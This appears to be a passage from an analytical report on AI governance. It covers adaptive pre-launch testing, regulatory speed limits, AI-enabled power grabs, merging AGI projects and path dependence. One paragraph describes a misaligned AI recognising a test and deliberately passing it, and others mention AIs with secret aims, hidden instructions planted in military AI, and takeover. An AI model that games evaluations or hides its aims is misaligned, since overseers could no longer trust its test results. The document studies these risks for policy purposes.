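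The developers revise their estimate after every test and reconsider about every 18 days whether to launch. The best plan is therefore a policy that specifies whether to launch for each date and record of test results, rather than a fixed launch date. Under this policy, they may launch early after several passes or keep working after several failures.

Even one crude test is informative. Research lowers the average risk from 50 to 40 percent before the first test. A pass then lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The tests are much worse at telling moderate risks apart. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 10 percent risk would pass three tests in a row 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would do so 51 percent of the time. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass all three less than 1 percent of the time.

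Under the best policy, developers typically launch within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. Testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes lowers the risk at launch, and either way people are better off on average. The gains look small, partly because the tests are rare. At the research rates in Bostrom's scenarios, developers get only two tests in the first 1.3 years, one after about two months and the other after about seven. Bostrom adds that real tests could show researchers what to work on, a benefit the model omits.

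The assumption that dangerous systems fail more often is less secure. A misaligned AI that recognised a test might pass it on purpose. If the three most dangerous kinds of system in the model always passed, a pass on the first test would raise the estimated risk slightly, to 41 percent. Developers who followed the policy without knowing this would launch sooner after a pass, when they should have been more worried.

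Bostrom also stresses that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A legal minimum wait of the kind Amodei wants would give developers time for testing, but on its own it would end on the same day whether the model passed or failed. Another rule is needed to determine what happens after a failure.

### Speed limits that respond to evidence

People discover some of a technology's dangers only by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who can learn both by waiting and by letting people use the technology. Waiting postpones the technology's benefits, while use may spread something dangerous that nobody can take back.

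An invented example shows why this irreversibility matters. Suppose a new technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe, in which case full use is worth 1 a year. Otherwise full use is worth −2 a year. The technology could be used for ten years, and people will find out after the first year whether it is safe, even if they haven't used it. If they can't withdraw it, going to full scale immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 a year, or 1 over the decade. Waiting a year and then using the technology only if it is safe is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If people could withdraw a dangerous technology after the first year, starting immediately would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, and they would have no reason to wait.

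Now suppose people can learn only by using the technology. They could begin at a tenth of full scale and expand only if it proved safe. Even if they could never withdraw that first tenth, this approach would be worth about 5.8, far better than starting at full scale. A company that gained all the benefits and bore none of the harm would still prefer to start at full scale, which would be worth 7 to it.

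Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit for such a company. At each date, the regulator limits how far the company may develop or deploy the technology. It sets the limit at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what people have learned so far.

The speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee available to a regulator that does not know what the company has learned privately or how much of the harm the company would bear. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator's own preferred path. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Since the company is at least as eager to proceed as society, anything that makes it hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too. Society therefore never does worse than it would under the regulator's preferred path.

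Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule would be at least as good against every possible company and better against some. A company that expects the rules to change might speed up or hold back to influence the new ones. With the adaptive limit, the regulator has no reason to abandon its plan, so it need not commit in advance. Gan's regulator, by contrast, commits to its promises before it knows how productive safety research is. The unknowns also differ, since Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator is uncertain whether the technology is dangerous.

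Koh and Sanguanmoo's result also holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research, provided that making it safe is no easier once it is widely used. Going slowly then gives a regulator time to learn about the danger and gives others time to reduce it.

But the model has only one company and no foreign rival that could overtake it. The model's regulator can stop the technology from advancing but can never reverse it. This is realistic for published methods and for AI models anyone can download, but too pessimistic for an AI model that its developer can withdraw. Learning by doing also works only if people survive the failures they learn from. A regulator can allow a little more of a technology that causes accidents and watch what happens, but it cannot learn this way about a system whose first serious failure would be an irreversible takeover.

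### Seizing power with AI's help

A route could also end in lasting control by a few people, even if the AI does exactly what they tell it to. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that people cannot leave this problem for aligned superintelligence to solve. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company before superintelligence exists. The group would then control the superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

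They expect this danger to arrive before the danger of a takeover by AI alone, because an AI that helps a president or a chief executive starts with a great deal of power, while one acting against everyone has to acquire it from nothing. This is plausible, but an AI with secret aims of its own could pose as such a helper, and then the two dangers would arrive together.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can resign or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could do the work of both and would obey whoever controlled it. A ruler could also save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing the workforce with fresh copies, so that its loyalty never faded. A company insider might insert hidden instructions into military AI before the armed forces bought it.

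Economic leads could become permanent too. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, economies grow at an accelerating rate, with size e^(t²) at time t, and one group is a unit of time ahead. Its economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. If everyone slowed down in proportion, the same gap would open over a longer period. It would shrink only if those behind used the time to catch up.

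Some protections, such as an agreement to share power, are available only early on. Nobody yet knows who would win a race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power to a 20 percent chance of all of it, so the United States and China could both gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign. A slower route leaves more time to negotiate, but if the leader becomes obvious during a long pause, the chance to reach an agreement may disappear before anyone has built superintelligence.

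### One project or several

Some people want to combine the leading AI companies into one project, so that they stop racing and share a single set of precautions. The main safety argument is that fewer developers would create fewer chances of a catastrophe. If five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing one, the total risk is about 23 percent. A single project with a 10 percent chance would be twice as dangerous as any one of them but would still more than halve the total. However, the projects' risks are not really independent. If one project discovered how to align superintelligence and published the method, all five would become safer, while a mistake in a shared method could make all five fail.

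Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but it could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the results. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, stopping at the crucial moment would be politically harder.

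Security is just as uncertain, because a single project would give thieves fewer places to attack but a much stronger reason to try. Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Experts at competing companies can expose misconduct at their rivals, and the companies have to sell their best systems to keep their customers. A single project could keep its best system for itself, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect secret loyalties in it. A government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could drop that requirement later, whereas a company can't choose to have no competitors.

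An international project might be safer than a national one because its members would watch each other. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively prefers a project led by democratic countries to private companies, an American government project, or one run by the United Nations. Its plan takes Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to share communication satellites, as its model:

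- The United States holds 52 percent of the votes and can decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and whether to deploy it, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders suggested, the United States would need at least five others.
- Half the data centres are in the United States and the rest are in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country have access to switches that can shut them all down.
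- Each founder holds part of the encrypted model, and nobody can decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agree.
- The treaty is temporary. Members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than any that would otherwise happen, so it would probably bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts this because a large lead would let the project pause and resume development when it chose, and Forethought considers even a few months' pause during rapid progress hugely valuable. A route that is faster overall could therefore include a pause when it is most useful, but only if the project's leaders used their lead to slow down, which the voting rules would not require.

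The checks also have to work in a crisis. An American government that decided to break the treaty might disable the switches in its own data centres before announcing anything. It might also be reluctant to give up a temporary advantage on the agreed date. *AGI and World Government*, another Forethought publication, argues that the case for a multilateral and explicitly temporary arrangement is stronger if the first AGI project could effectively become a world government. But that possibility also makes the end date harder to enforce, because a project powerful enough to govern the world could ignore its own charter.

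### How the enforcer changes the result

A slower route can spread power if rivals, legislatures and the public use the time to catch up with the leading developer, but it can also concentrate power if whoever enforces the slowdown keeps access to AI that no one else can use.

| Who enforces the slowdown | How it could spread power | How it could concentrate power |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | Competitors catch up while it waits | It keeps using its best model internally |
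| One government | Companies must sell access before using new models for research | Officials favour one company or exempt their own projects |
| Several governments | No country gets far ahead, and each inspects the others | The members exclude every other country |
| One international project | Several countries share control of the model | No competitor remains to expose abuse |

The design of a delay can matter more than its length. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would let the public use a new model before its developer could use it for AI research. A nine-month ban on release would slow the spread of AI for just as long, but only the developer would have the model during that time. Someone worried mainly about misaligned AI might find both rules useful, but someone worried about a coup should strongly prefer the lag.

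Competition does not guarantee freedom either. Several companies could sell their best models to the same government, and a race could leave legislators no time to limit how that government uses them. The case for several projects is strongest if each could expose or resist another's abuses, and weakest if one is about to pull far ahead.

### The first systems and their successors

Katja Grace argues in a post for AI Impacts that it might be worth choosing care over speed even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Today's systems shape the ones that follow, so different starting points may lead to very different futures. She expects events would unfold quite differently if the first roughly human-level AI were a brain emulation than if it resembled GPT. People who want to go as fast as possible are asking for "the first future to which there is a path", and it would be a coincidence if that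 were the best one.

Later AI systems could inherit the character of earlier ones in several ways. Developers train new models on the outputs of old ones and increasingly use AI to do the research. Companies build chips and data centres suited to the methods they already use, and customers and laws adapt to the products that exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that early standards for how AI advisers behave, such as whether they flatter their users or challenge them, could carry over to superintelligent ones. As an example of how long early rules can last, they note that the last major international agreement on outer space has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

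The first choice matters less if later developers can easily change course. Suppose there are two kinds of AI, and each new generation has a 1 percent chance of switching from one to the other. After ten generations, there would be a 91 percent chance that the world had the kind it started with. If the chance of switching were 10 percent, that figure would be 55 percent, so the starting point would hardly matter.

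The main objection is that nobody can foresee which start is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of intellectual progress happening between 1925 and 1935, and observe that people trying hard to predict it would have missed many of the major developments. If experts cannot tell which of three kinds of AI will lead to the best future, delaying to choose between them gains nothing. Suppose the three futures would be worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A random choice is worth 0.5 on average. Experts who identified the best future half the time, and otherwise chose at random between the other two, would raise the average only to about 0.56.

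Grace's argument also doesn't show that delay alone leads to a better start. Companies that paused for ten years might then build the same system they would have built without the pause. A slower route helps only if people use the time to develop alternatives, and they may have to build those alternatives to learn some of what they need to know about them.

People can compare starting points without predicting the distant future by asking whether developers could replace the first systems, whether outsiders could inspect them, and whether several groups would have access to them. A starting point with these properties makes a wrong choice easier to correct, though it might still lead somewhere worse than another would have. Settling other planets or signing a permanent peace would be irreversible, so a society that insisted on keeping every choice open could never do either. But people can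 make those decisions later, when they know more about where each would lead.
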